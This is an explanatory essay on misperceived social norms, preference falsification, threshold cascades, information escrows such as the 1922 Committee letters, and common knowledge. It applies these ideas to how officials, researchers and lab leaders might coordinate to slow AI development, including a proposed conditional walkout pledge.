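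Some of the evidence is what we would expect if people guessed towards the middle. In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,653 adults in 11 countries. Depending on the country, between 71% and 88% of people believed humans are at least partly causing climate change. The average guess of this share was too low by between 7.5 points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil, but it was above half in every country. They also overestimated, by 6 to 11 points, the few per cent who deny that the climate is changing. Gavrilets and colleagues report a similar reversal for affirmative action. People underestimate support for it in countries where most approve of it and overestimate support where most don't. Gavrilets and colleagues attribute this to a time lag while opinion crosses the midpoint, but guessing towards the middle would also produce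 this pattern.

A drift towards 50% can't explain everything, however. It can pull a guess down to 50% but no further, and the American guesses about climate policy averaged between 37% and 43%. Many of them clustered around 25% as well as 50%, although 75%, also a round number, would have been much more accurate. In the 125-country survey, the average guess was too low in every country, including the 11 where no more than half of the people were willing to pay. Had people been drifting towards the middle, the average guess should have been too high in most of those 11. Bursztyn and Yang also checked for the drift directly. They found that people were not noticeably more accurate when the true figure was near the middle of the scale, and that how lopsided the errors were had little to do with the true figure.

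Drift seems able to explain most of a gap between 80% and 60%, but not one between 66% and 38%. So if AI researchers guessed that 55% of their colleagues wanted a slowdown when the true figure was 75%, that would be weak evidence of hidden support. A guess of 30% would be much stronger evidence.

The other possible weakness is that these surveys measure actual support by what people say about themselves. It is easy to agree to give 1% of one's income when nobody collects the money. Bursztyn and Yang point out that on sensitive subjects, what people say about others may be closer to the truth than what they say about themselves, as researchers found with social distancing during the pandemic. If so, people who guess that support is lower than the poll shows may be right.

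Researchers have ways to check for this. In Saudi Arabia, Bursztyn and colleagues asked some men in a way that hid their individual answers, and support for women working hardly changed (80%, compared with 82% when they asked directly). The climate survey's designers found in an American sample that people who said they would give 1% of their income donated 43% more to a climate charity than people who said they wouldn't. So the answer is some evidence of willingness to give, although it doesn't show that 69% of the world would pay every month. Likewise, rivals who discount a chief executive's conditional promise to pause aren't necessarily misjudging him.

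### What happens when people learn the truth

If people hold back because they misjudge how many others agree, telling them the true number should change what they do. Only an experiment can show whether it does, because the survey results have two possible explanations. In the 125 countries, people whose estimate of the share of others willing to pay was 10 points higher were on average about 4.6 points more likely to be willing themselves. If the estimate caused the willingness, closing the 26-point worldwide gap would raise the share willing to pay by about 12 points. But projection, in which willing people assume that others are willing too, would produce the same correlation.

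The strongest positive result comes from Riyadh, where Bursztyn and colleagues brought together 500 married men aged 18 to 35, in sessions of 30 from the same neighbourhood. The average man knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three-quarters of the men underestimated how many in their session had agreed, even though a good guess earned a reward.

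The researchers then told a random half of the men the true number for their session. At the end, every man chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. About 32% of the men who had heard the true number chose the job service, compared with 23% of those who had not. The information raised sign-ups only among men who had underestimated support, from 21% to about 33%.

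Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men. In the informed group, 16% said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the other group, and 6% said their wives had been to an interview, compared with 1%. The sample was too small to show whether more wives in the informed group were employed.

A second experiment involved about 300 women who had told a survey company that they were interested in phoning people from home. The company offered them a choice between that job and a similar one in shopping malls at 20% higher pay. Some of the women first learned that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working. This information raised the share who chose the mall job from 18% to 33%, and the share who turned up for it from 15% to 26%.

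Geiger and colleagues tried the same kind of correction on climate change, with much less success. They reminded participants in their 11 countries of their own guesses, and also told a random half the true national figure. Among people who believed in human-caused climate change, those told the true figure were 0.05 standard deviations more willing to give strangers their opinion on the subject. With a difference that small, a randomly chosen person from the informed group would be more willing than one from the other group about 51 times in 100. The plausible range for the effect included zero.

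Nothing else clearly changed. Informed people were no more willing to change how they lived, did not rate climate change as a higher priority for their government, and were no more confident that people in their country could work together to prevent the damage. Their estimates of how many others would change their lives or wanted government action were about 1.5 points higher, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

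Geiger and colleagues ran a follow-up with 219 Brazilians to check whether people had ignored the number. Those who had seen the true figure of 88% raised their guesses, with an average among believers of 73%, compared with 64% in the uninformed group. The message corrected a good part of the error, at least in Brazil, but the corrected belief had little effect on what people were willing to do. Geiger and colleagues hope that even a slight increase in talking could lead to more, as each conversation corrects somebody else's beliefs. That is possible, but an effect this close to zero gives little reason to expect it.

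They also point to a similar failure in a study that compared climate messages in 63 countries. Describing public agreement that climate change is a global emergency changed the belief it targeted but no other measured outcome. People in those countries had little room to become more convinced. According to *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, average belief in climate change was already about 86%, and support for climate policies was about 72%.

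Bursztyn and Yang found that, across the wider literature, corrections nearly always move beliefs in the right direction. In about 40% of the studies that allowed the comparison, beliefs moved at least halfway to the truth, and in none did people overshoot. Narratives and training tended to correct errors better than bare statistics, which suggests that a list of pledges with reasons might correct beliefs better than a total count. However, large changes in behaviour appeared mostly in studies that measured it immediately after the correction. The Saudi experiment is unusual in showing effects months later, although it relied on the husbands' own reports.

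### Why it worked in Riyadh

Powdthavee and Geiger call the evidence on corrections mixed and say that corrections work best where the gaps are large. The Saudi results support this in one respect, since only the men who had guessed too low responded. The people corrected in the climate study had smaller gaps, since believers in Brazil guessed 14.5 points too low and those in Indonesia did not underestimate at all. But if the size of the gap were the main reason, the message should have worked noticeably better in Brazil than in Indonesia, and Geiger and colleagues found little variation between countries.

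The researchers suspect that earlier studies exaggerated the effect of such messages by inventing a high level of agreement. Their own study used real polls, which may explain why its results were weaker than those of some previous climate experiments. It doesn't explain why the results differed from those in Riyadh, where the numbers were also real.

A better explanation is how closely the message matched the decision people faced. The Saudi men learned that their neighbours approved of the thing they were about to decide on. The people in the climate study learned that their compatriots believed in human-caused climate change, but then had to say whether they would change how they lived. Geiger and colleagues think that messages about climate *action* might work better, although these could backfire in countries where few people act.

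The Saudi men could also act on what they learned, because by custom a husband usually had the final word on his wife's work, and signing her up took only a moment. But nobody in the climate study could set government policy, and one person's sacrifices make almost no difference to the climate.

The model of Gavrilets and colleagues helps show why the kind of obstacle matters. Leaving aside any direct benefit, a person's gain from speaking or acting for a new norm is *k₁y* + *k₂ỹ* − *c*. Here *y* is his own attitude and *ỹ* is what he believes the average attitude to be, both on a scale from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). The cost of acting is *c*, and *k₁* and *k₂* are the weights he gives to his own view and other people's. If both weights are 1 and the cost is 0.3, someone with an attitude of 0.5 who thinks the average is −0.4 gains −0.2, so he does nothing. If he learns that the average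 is really 0.5, his gain rises to 0.7 and he acts. But if the cost is 1.2, the same correction raises his gain only from −1.1 to −0.2, and he still does nothing. A survey would then show a corrected belief and no change in behaviour, much as in Brazil.

People may also respond more to information about others they know. The men in Riyadh heard about neighbours, many of whom they knew and who might later notice that their wives were working, whereas the Brazilians heard about a whole country of strangers. But the women in the recruitment experiment also heard about strangers and responded strongly, so familiarity isn't essential if the information is about people whose disapproval would otherwise be an obstacle.

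Correcting people's beliefs about how many others agree on one question may not correct their beliefs on another. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a later survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh. These students also underestimated support for women working, but their answers about its effect on the family followed markedly different patterns. Likewise, correcting beliefs about support for slowing AI development might not correct beliefs about support for a pause.

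Judged by these conditions, a conditional pledge by company leaders looks promising at first. It concerns the exact act in question, a chief executive has far more power over his lab than a citizen has over the climate, and the audience is a handful of rivals he knows by name. But a husband in Riyadh who learned that his neighbours approved could let his wife work whether or not their wives did, while a lab in the stag hunt also needs its rivals to hold back. An employee who would like to sign a statement is closer to the husband's position, because learning that his colleagues agree may be enough to remove his fear of their disapproval.

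## The fear of speaking first, and ways of counting that reduce it

An employee may know that most of his colleagues want a slowdown and still say nothing, because a manager can easily pass over one critic for promotion but would struggle to punish fifty. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, call the greater risk of speaking first a first-mover disadvantage. Their main example is sexual harassment at universities. The first woman to accuse a professor must defend her credibility alone, while later accusers have the earlier ones to back them up.

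An honest poll may not help an official who favours AI restraint but fears his minister, because learning that his colleagues agree with him doesn't change what the minister can do. A poll did help in Riyadh, where the researchers had counted the views of the same neighbours whose disapproval might have held the men back.

### Hiding a view that costs too much to express

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, built a theory of revolution on this fear. In preference falsification, people hide their private view, which he defines as the position they would take in a secret ballot. People in his model weigh their reputation against their integrity when they decide what to say in public. A public stand helps their reputation more when more people share it. Hiding their real view compromises their integrity, and more so if they feel strongly. They don't consider whether speaking up will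 change the country, because one voice is too small to matter.

Suppose an official would lose 10 points of reputation by being the only one to call for AI restraint, and 0.1 points less for each colleague who has already done so. If he would lose 3 points of integrity by staying silent, he is ready to speak once 70 colleagues have. An official who would lose 9 points by staying silent needs only 10 colleagues to go first. Neither calculation includes colleagues' private views. Even if a poll showed that the whole ministry agreed with him, the first official to speak would still lose 10 points, unless the poll also led him to expect others to join in quickly.

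Kuran wanted to explain why revolutions that look inevitable afterwards surprise almost everyone at the time. In September 1977, 16 months before the end of Iran's monarchy, the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure. In the spring of 1978, even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the opposition from exile, told close associates that the Shah would survive the unrest. Kuran argued that Iranians who disliked the regime hid their views while the opposition looked weak. When the opposition seemed to grow slightly, some of them joined it openly, which made it safer for others to follow. He later applied the idea to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never*, arguing that people who hid their dislike of communist governments had misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed.

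The theory is easier to apply afterwards than beforehand, because while people are silent, anybody can claim that a cause has hidden support. People who oppose a movement can also start hiding their views once it is winning. Many of the Shah's supporters went over to Khomeini when the Shah seemed likely to lose. If AI restraint became the popular position in a ministry or a lab, some of the late converts would probably be hiding their doubts.

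### A hundred officials who agree

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number of others they must see act before they join in. At that point, the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. People with the same opinion can have very different thresholds. For example, Granovetter expects untenured teachers to wait for more colleagues to strike than tenured teachers would, because untenured teachers are easier to fire.

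Suppose 100 officials all favour AI restraint, and each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must say so publicly before he will. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The official with a threshold of 0 speaks first, and the one with a threshold of 1 then joins him. Two people have now spoken, so the official with a threshold of 2 speaks as well, and the chain continues until all 100 have spoken.

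Suppose the official with a threshold of 1 becomes slightly more cautious and needs to hear from two people before speaking. The boldest official still speaks, but the other 99 stay silent because nobody is willing to be second. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51, and all 100 still want restraint. But a reporter counting public supporters would now find one, compared with 100 before the change. Granovetter, whose version of the example was about a riot, concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

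*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives a general test for whether such a chain will reach everyone. For every number L from 0 to 99, more than L people must have a threshold of L or lower. The altered ministry fails at L = 1, because only one official has a threshold of 1 or lower. Even an enthusiastic group can fail. If all 100 officials had a threshold of 1, each would wait for one other person to go first, so nobody would start.

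Real people are less exact about when they will act. Macy and Evtushenko replaced the strict rule with a probability of acting that rises smoothly as the number of others acting approaches the threshold. At one of the settings they used, someone who wants two others to act first still acts about 45% of the time when only one has. At that rate, the chain in the altered ministry would probably get past the gap within a round or two. In their simulations, a little randomness made the outcome depend less on any one person's threshold, and it could start a chain in a group where nobody was willing to go first.

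This effect was much stronger in large groups, so it offers more hope for thousands of employees than for five or six chief executives. The simulated people could also fall silent again without penalty, but an employee can't so easily take back public criticism of his company.

### Opening all the promises at once

The altered ministry got stuck because its officials had to speak in turn. Suppose instead that each official writes "I will speak if at least this many others do", with his own number filled in, and gives the pledge to a trusted organiser in a sealed envelope. The organiser opens all the envelopes together and looks for the largest group in which each member is joined by at least as many others as he required.

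To find it, she starts with everybody and crosses out anyone who asked for more companions than the group has. Each removal shrinks the group, so she repeats the check until nobody else has to go. In the altered ministry she crosses out nobody, because even the most cautious official asked for only 99 others, and there are 99. All 100 names become public on the same day.

Whether one official speaks alone or all 100 speak together, everyone who speaks has enough company, so both outcomes are self-consistent. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the economist Thomas Schelling's main finding about such models was that they can have more than one equilibrium. Officials who speak in turn start from nobody and stop at the smallest equilibrium. The organiser works down from everybody and stops at the largest. She has to announce this rule in advance, because publishing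 only one name would also keep every promise in the envelopes.

Her method doesn't always reach everyone. Suppose ten officials in the altered ministry, those with thresholds from 40 to 49, change their minds about restraint and send no envelope. The ten most cautious officials each want at least 90 others, but only 89 are available, so she crosses them out. The ten who wanted between 80 and 89 others now have only 79, so she crosses them out too, and continues until 40 officials are left. The ten refusals have shortened the list by 60 names, although 40 speakers is still much better than one.

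Most real schemes set one trigger for everybody, and it only needs to be high enough to get the group past the gap. If all 100 officials favour restraint and the trigger is 50 signatures, the 50 officials who need at most 49 others to join them can safely sign. Once their names are public, the official who was waiting for 50 speaks up, then the one who was waiting for 51, and the rest follow.

### What each way of counting reveals

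Ways of counting supporters differ in what they show while the signatures are still coming in, and in who gets to see the names.

| Way of counting | What the public sees during collection | Who learns the names |
|---|---|---|
| Open list with names | Names and total | Everyone, immediately |
| Anonymous signatures | Total | Only the organiser, if he checks identities |
| Running tally of conditional pledges | Total | The organiser, then everyone if enough people sign |
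| Secret deposit | Nothing | The organiser, then the chosen recipients if enough people sign |
| Secret ballot | Nothing until the result | Nobody learns how anyone voted |

An open list with names works much like speaking in turn. Anonymous signatures let people who are more cautious add to the total. On 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* had 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. But an anonymous signature reassures the next person less, because he can't point to a colleague who has taken the same risk. A running tally encourages people if signatures come quickly and may put them off if they don't.

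Ayres and Unkovic call the secret deposit an information escrow. A person gives sensitive information to an intermediary, who passes it on only under conditions fixed in advance. For example, a student could deposit a complaint about a professor with instructions to forward it only if two other people accuse him too. She is then unlikely to have to face him alone. She also can't know whether her complaint is the first or the one that releases the rest.

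This secrecy makes the complaints more believable, because unless the accusers colluded, none of them can have copied the others. It would also make the final number of signers on an AI restraint pledge better evidence of what they privately wanted, since nobody could join just because the list was growing.

The main drawback is that some deposits are never released. A student who would otherwise have complained openly might use the escrow and wait for a second accuser who never appears. Ayres and Unkovic would therefore let depositors go public at any time. A pledge on AI restraint needs the same rule. Otherwise the one official willing to speak alone might leave his name in the escrow, and if too few others signed, the public would not hear from anyone.

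A secret ballot removes most of the fear of speaking first, and it gives a count of supporters whether support is high or low. It also comes closest to measuring what Kuran means by a private preference. But the voters haven't promised to do anything, and they still don't know which of their colleagues would join them.

### Letters to the 1922 Committee

British Conservative MPs remove their party leaders through a system that combines an escrow with a secret ballot. An MP who wants a vote on the leader writes privately to the chairman of the 1922 Committee, which represents the party's MPs who hold no government post. Until 2024, the chairman had to arrange a ballot of all the party's MPs once 15% of them had written, and a leader who lost it had to step down.

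Graham Brady chaired the committee from 2010 to 2024. In *I'd only received 10 no-confidence letters when Sunak called the election*, Brady recalls that only he knew how many letters he had and who had sent them. He accepted letters in any form as long as he could verify the sender, according to PoliticsHome's *How the process for a confidence vote in the Conservative leader works*. The House of Commons Library notes that MPs could withdraw their letters at any time. The system also protects MPs more than most conditional pledges would protect their signers, because enough letters trigger a secret ballot rather than the publication of names.

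Brady never published a running total of letters. PoliticsHome explains that a total could put off MPs who feared being the one to trigger a vote, or encourage others to time their letters for effect. One Tuesday morning in December 2018, a colleague gave Brady the 48th letter, which was enough for a vote on Theresa May. Another MP then came to his office and withdrew an earlier letter because the timing was bad. The total fell to 47, then reached the threshold again that afternoon. Brady also recounts in *The inside story of the no confidence vote* that the total had reached 47 and then fallen to 44 within the previous month. If the number had been public, every wavering MP would have known that one letter could decide whether there was a vote.

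Three leaders have faced a ballot under the 15% rule:

| Leader | Letters needed | Voted against | Voted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iain Duncan Smith, 2003 | 25 | 90 | 75 |
| Theresa May, 2018 | 48 | 117 | 200 |
| Boris Johnson, 2022 | 54 | 148 | 211 |

Each time, more than twice as many MPs voted against the leader as the number of letters needed to call the vote. May's case is the clearest because, by Brady's account, he had about 48 letters on the day before the vote. Roughly 70 MPs therefore voted against her without having asked for the vote, even in confidence. Some may not have trusted the secrecy, and others may have been waiting for a better moment, since a leader who won was normally safe from another vote for a year.

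May and Johnson both won their ballots but resigned within a year. This fits the idea that revealing a large minority of opponents can weaken a leader. But May also faced deadlock over Brexit, and Johnson resigned after a new scandal and a wave of ministerial resignations, so it is hard to say how much the published numbers contributed.

Secrecy also makes bluffing easy. In April 2024 the MP Simon Clarke told reporters that around 50 colleagues had written letters against Rishi Sunak, when Brady had nine. The Independent's *Just 10 Tory MPs sent no-confidence letters* reported that he had ten when Sunak called the general election the next month. Norton, in *Lord Norton reviews 'Kingmaker'*, points out that a few MPs who say they have written, truthfully or not, can start speculation that damages the leader. Some MPs do announce real letters. In 2022, Bob Neill publicly joined what the Law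 Gazette called a growing list of MPs who had written against Johnson, which was in effect an open list alongside the secret one. Campaigners for a secret pledge on AI restraint would also be tempted to hint that it nearly had enough signatures.

Whoever runs an escrow can also make it useless by raising the number of pledges needed to trigger it. *Rule change makes it harder for Tories to ditch leader* (McKeon, 2024) reports that in November 2024 the committee raised the requirement from 15% of the party's MPs to a third, or from 19 letters to 41. The new chairman, Bob Blackman, said he did not expect any more problems of this kind "ever". In all three earlier ballots, more than a third of voting MPs had opposed the leader. But under the new rule, May's opponents, who had struggled to collect 48 letters, would have needed 106 to get a ballot at all.

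### A walkout pledge for AI researchers

A proposal from May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, would combine an escrow with a running tally. Each signer would agree to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier lab signed. The author left both numbers open and wanted to survey researchers before launch to find out which version, if any, they would accept. Signers could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety research. The proposal was based on a recent moratorium in synthetic biology, in which researchers voluntarily gave up work on mirror life, which they had pioneered, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

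The author's provisional list of labs was OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Researchers would sign on a secure website with their real names and prove where they worked. The site would keep the names secret until the trigger but publish the number of signers at each lab under a label such as "Org A". The author hoped the public would see from the tally how many researchers would make a personal sacrifice to slow the race, and signers would have warning when a walkout was getting close.

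The trigger counts signatures, not walkouts, so the researchers can't end up all waiting for one another to stop work. But nobody walks out unless all seven labs reach N signers. If N is 50 and six labs have hundreds of signers while the seventh has 49, the walkout doesn't happen. Even if each lab had an 80% chance of reaching N, independently of the others, the chance of all seven doing so would be 21%. Using the same N for every lab also requires a much larger share of the staff at a small lab than at a big one, which a percentage would avoid.

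The tally protects signers less than Brady's silence protected MPs. Once six labs have enough signatures and the seventh is one short, the next signer there may realise that his signature will start an industry-wide walkout. The labels are meant to hide which lab is which, but a researcher could work out his own lab's label by signing and watching which number went up, unless the site added signatures in batches. If the labels did work, a researcher who saw 125 signers at "Org C" wouldn't know whether they were his colleagues or a rival's staff, and for many people that would affect whether they felt safe to sign.

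Verifying identities is harder than it was for Brady, who dealt with a few hundred MPs in the same building. The website would have to check people at seven companies without alerting their employers. The obvious method is to email people's work addresses, but employers may be able to see the messages, and the author doubts that such an address can be confirmed without risk. Even the opening survey would probably need approval from an ethics board, and therefore a university or research institute as a partner, because it would ask identifiable people about plans that could get them fired.

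If the pledge succeeded, the site would publish the names, and the signers would have to defy their managers. They would have some safety in numbers, because a lab would lose a lot by dismissing 50 researchers at once, but it might still dismiss a few. Some researchers couldn't afford several months without pay in any case. The author would let people revoke a pledge if their circumstances changed, and would expect them to do so if they changed employer, so the count could fall, as Brady's did.

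Researchers on work visas have even more to lose. The proposal cites an estimate that about two-thirds of the top AI talent in the United States was educated abroad, mostly in China and India. Some have since become citizens or permanent residents. According to the author, those on an H-1B, a visa that requires an employer's sponsorship, would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs. They are in the same position as Granovetter's teachers without tenure. They may want restraint as much as anyone else but need far more people to join them before they sign.

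Staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek might face government scrutiny and punishments beyond losing their jobs, and China has fewer precedents for this kind of collective action. If the trigger included both companies, too few signatures at either would block the walkout everywhere. Western researchers might refuse to sign if the two companies were left out, and the author asked readers whether a pledge without them would still be worth having.

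One reader doubted that even the American part would work without the labs just behind the leaders. The reader estimated that the developers they considered untrustworthy were two to five months behind, so a year-long pause would need help from xAI's staff. The author replied that xAI and Meta were already on the list. The reader also suggested that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author thought that labs still needed their researchers, but conceded that the time when a walkout could have a major effect might be ending. If it does end, even a walkout that met its trigger at all seven labs would put the signers' jobs at risk without slowing the race much.

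## Common knowledge, or knowing that others know

When the organiser of a sealed-envelope pledge publishes all 100 names on the same morning, each official learns who else has signed and that the other 99 have seen the same list. If she had instead phoned them one at a time with the same names, each might wonder whether anyone else had been called. That doubt matters to people who will act only if others do.

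The writer Yascha Mounk pointed out in an interview with the psychologist Steven Pinker that in everyday speech, common knowledge means what educated people know, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. Game theorists use the term more strictly and distinguish it from two weaker conditions. A person has private knowledge of a fact if he knows it but doesn't know whether others do. A group has mutual knowledge if everyone in it knows the fact, even if each member thinks he is the only one. The group has common knowledge if everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

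A fact is mutual knowledge when everyone knows it. It is common knowledge when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that too, and so on without end. The marchers who said that "everyone knows" the AI race is reckless were describing mutual knowledge at most. They could have been right even if every lab leader believed that his rivals thought he was enthusiastic about the race.

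According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), the philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in 1969 and Robert Aumann defined it mathematically in 1976, though a less famous report by Friedell came before both. Lewis later called the name unfortunate because common knowledge in his sense can be false. For example, four chief executives could all believe that all four want a pause, and believe that the others believe it, when one of them is lying.

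Lewis argued that common knowledge does not require people to think through an endless chain of beliefs, which nobody can do. If people openly witness an event together, and each knows that the others will draw the same conclusion from it, every level of the chain follows.

A puzzle about a barbecue shows how much an announcement can add to what everyone already knows. Two guests have sauce on their faces. Each guest can see every face but his own, so everyone can see at least one messy face. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy guests wipe their faces. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each messy guest then realises that if his own face were clean, the other messy guest would have seen only clean faces and wiped hers at once. Both wipe their faces at the second ring. Everyone could already see what the cook told them, but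 until he spoke, neither messy guest could be sure that the other saw any sauce.

### Two leaders who are both willing

Anna and Ben run the only two labs in a small stag hunt. A leader who restrains gets 10 if the other also restrains and 0 if not, while a leader who races always gets 6. Each therefore restrains only if more than 60% sure that the other will. Both would prefer joint restraint, but at first each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other would race regardless.

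A friend privately tells Anna that Ben wants restraint, and tells Ben the same about Anna, but doesn't tell either that he has spoken to the other. Anna now knows that Ben is willing, but as far as she knows, he still gives her no more than a 50% chance of showing restraint. She therefore expects him to race, and she races too. Ben reasons the same way, so both still race even though each now knows that the other wants restraint.

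Suppose the friend goes back to Anna and tells her that Ben knows about her. She still doesn't know whether Ben knows that she knows about *him*. If he doesn't, he will think she expects him to race, so he will expect her to race and will race himself. Another private message would only move the doubt up a level. Anna needs to expect Ben to rely on what he has learned, and he will do so only if he expects her to rely on it too. If the friend had told them both over the same dinner, they could have settled the matter there.

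### The email game

Rubinstein showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) that this kind of doubt can survive any number of messages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* works through an example about two friends choosing between restaurants, and the same payoffs can describe Anna and Ben.

A new training method has a 51% chance of being safe, in which case both labs do best by racing ahead with it. It has a 49% chance of being dangerous, in which case both do best by holding back. If both make the right choice, each gets 2. A lab that holds back alone loses 4, and all other outcomes are worth 0. Only Anna can tell whether the method is dangerous. If it is, her computer emails Ben's, his automatically confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Anna and Ben can each see how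 many messages their own computer has sent.

1. If the method is safe, Anna sends nothing and races.
2. If Ben receives nothing, he can be about 99% sure that the method is safe and that Anna is racing. The only other possibility is that it is dangerous and her email went astray, which had a chance of about 0.5% at the outset, compared with 51%. So he races.
3. Suppose Anna has sent her email and had no reply. Either her email went astray, or it arrived and Ben's reply went astray. It is slightly more likely (50.25%) that her email never arrived, and then Ben is racing, by step 2. Since holding back gains her 2 if Ben does the same and costs her 4 if he doesn't, she would need to be more than two-thirds sure of him. She races, although she *knows* that the method is dangerous.
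4. Suppose Ben has received the email, replied and heard nothing more. By the same arithmetic, his reply probably went astray, which would leave Anna in the position described in step 3. So he races as well.

The same reasoning applies however long the exchange lasts. After 17 messages each, Anna and Ben both know about the danger, know that the other knows, and so on for many levels, yet they behave as if nobody had sent an email.

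The argument depends on how much a lab loses by holding back alone. If the loss were 1 instead of 4, Anna would need to be only slightly more than one-third sure that Ben would hold back. After sending one email and getting no reply, she would be 49.75% sure that he had received it, so they could both hold back after a single message. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 10, 0 and 6, the 60% threshold is high enough for the argument to work. So a fund to compensate any lab that stopped alone might do more for restraint than another round of private talks.

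Adding more people doesn't necessarily help. *Faulty Communication* shows that the result also holds for more than two players who hold public meetings but never all meet at once. American and Chinese lab leaders who met only in separate groups could have the same problem.

### Strong belief instead of certainty

Rubinstein thought his result clashed with common sense, because most people would surely hold back after a few confirmations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two explanations. Binmore and Samuelson showed that if messages take effort to send or read, people won't send or pay attention to long chains of them. Harvey Lederman attributes the clash to the assumption that perfect rationality is common knowledge. If Anna thinks it likely enough that Ben simply holds back when warned, she will hold back too, even if she is wrong about him.

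Lederman also doubts that people ever have full common knowledge, even of things in plain sight. Suppose Alice and Bob both look at a mast 300 cm tall. Alice can't rule out that it looks 299 cm tall to Bob, and if it did, Bob couldn't rule out that it looks 298 cm tall to her. Enough of these steps reach 100 cm, so Alice and Bob lack common knowledge even that the mast is taller than 100 cm. Lederman thinks people coordinate well enough anyway. Immerman objects that people can often rule out the values in between, for example if they know that all masts between 100 and 300 cm have been stolen. A pledge to "slow down substantially" has the problem Lederman describes, because each signer may read it slightly differently and suspect the others of reading it more loosely still. A pledge to stop training for six months has fewer possible readings between the strictest and the loosest.

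Monderer and Samet replaced certainty with a weaker condition, common *p*-belief. A fact is common *p*-belief if each person thinks it at least *p* likely to be true, thinks it at least *p* likely that all the others think so too, and so on. The weakest of these beliefs therefore determines whether the fact qualifies, regardless of how many levels there are. In the email game, the danger never becomes common 60% belief, because someone whose last message has had no reply is always less than 50% sure that it arrived. But once the first email has arrived, the danger is common 49% belief, so a lower threshold would make cooperation possible.

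In the stag hunt, suppose Anna and Ben attend a public event, after which it is common *p*-belief that both are willing, and each plans to restrain if that condition holds. Anna then sees a chance of at least *p* that Ben will restrain, so restraint is worth at least 10*p* to her, while racing is worth 6. If *p* is 0.7, restraint is worth at least 7, so she keeps to the plan, and so does Ben. If *p* is 0.5, restraint is only guaranteed to be worth 5, which is not enough. Cooperation is therefore possible when *p* is above 0.6, but it isn't certain, because Anna would still race if she expected Ben to ignore the event.

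### Experiments with private and public messages

*The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people care about these distinctions. The researchers ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. In an online game, each participant played a butcher or a baker and had a partner in the other trade. The baker could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit, or hot dog buns, which earned more only if the butcher made hot dogs. The butcher would do that only when the price was high. The researchers varied how the players learned about the price.

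| Kind of knowledge | What a baker knew | Share who tried to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Private | The price was high | About 15% |
| Shared | The butcher knew the price too | About 50% |
| Shared, one level deeper | The butcher also knew that the baker knew | About 50% |
| Common | A loudspeaker had told everyone | About 85% |

Kyle Thomas, the lead author, gave these figures in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015). The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* reports slightly more extreme figures: about 10%, just under half and about 90%.

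About half the players cooperated without common knowledge, many more than Rubinstein's argument suggests, but the loudspeaker still made a large difference. The game was easier than an AI race in one important respect, because the players knew that both trades would profit from working together, whereas a lab leader can't be sure that his rivals would profit from it.

People seem to recognise common knowledge by whether an event was public, even when they can't think through the whole chain. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) gave about 60 people short stories in which Edward and Sally both learn of an event, such as a car crash. When the two had witnessed it together, readers' average certainty that Edward knew about it was 88 out of 100. Their certainty fell only to 72.5 for a six-level thought about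 what Sally knew that he knew. The researchers then asked about an 18-level thought, which nobody could follow. For a public event, 63% of readers agreed that Edward and Sally still both knew, compared with 23% when one had learned of it without the other's knowledge. In a second study, which used cartoons, the figures were 89.5% for a public event and 17.5% for one that each had seen privately.

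People therefore seem to infer the whole chain directly from a public event, but a substantial minority also mistake private knowledge for common knowledge. Two of the three researchers made a similar mistake when designing the questions, until the third noticed. A minister who had read a confidential report might likewise assume that all his colleagues knew its contents, speak up, and find that no one joined him.

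A 2013 field experiment in San Bartolomé Quialana, a Mexican town of about 2,500 people, compared private and public delivery of the same message. The experiment, run in partnership with UNESCO, used an hour-long audio soap opera about a loving husband who gradually becomes violent. The town's loudspeaker broadcast it, but hills kept the sound from reaching some homes. Outside the loudspeaker's range, fieldworkers gave randomly chosen households the programme on a CD and hinted that it was an exclusive preview. Within range, they invited some households to listen together beside the town hall, and the others could hear the broadcast at home.

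Over the next few days, a survey team interviewed 340 people. The CD had no detectable effect compared with receiving nothing. People invited to the meeting were 20 percentage points more likely than people given the CD to sign a petition for a support group on violence against women. They were also much more likely to say that the community saw this violence as a serious problem. Households that could only hear the loudspeaker also changed their beliefs, but the evidence that they would act differently was weaker.

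The script described what the "citizens of Quialana" believed, so people with the CD had also heard a claim about their neighbours' opinions, but they had no reason to think their neighbours had heard it too. In Riyadh, by contrast, correcting men's beliefs changed their behaviour without a public announcement, perhaps because a husband could act on the information alone.

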